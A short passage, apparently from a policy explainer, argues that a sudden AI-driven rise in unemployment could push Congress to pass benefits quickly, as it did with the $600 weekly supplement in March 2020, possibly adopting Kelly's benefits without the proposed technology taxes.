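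A sudden rise in unemployment could also make Congress act quickly on benefits. In March 2020, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for the law that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and Trump signed it two days later. Congress borrowed the money because new taxes would have taken too long. If AI caused a similar emergency, Congress might well adopt something like Kelly's unemployment benefits without the taxes on technology companies.
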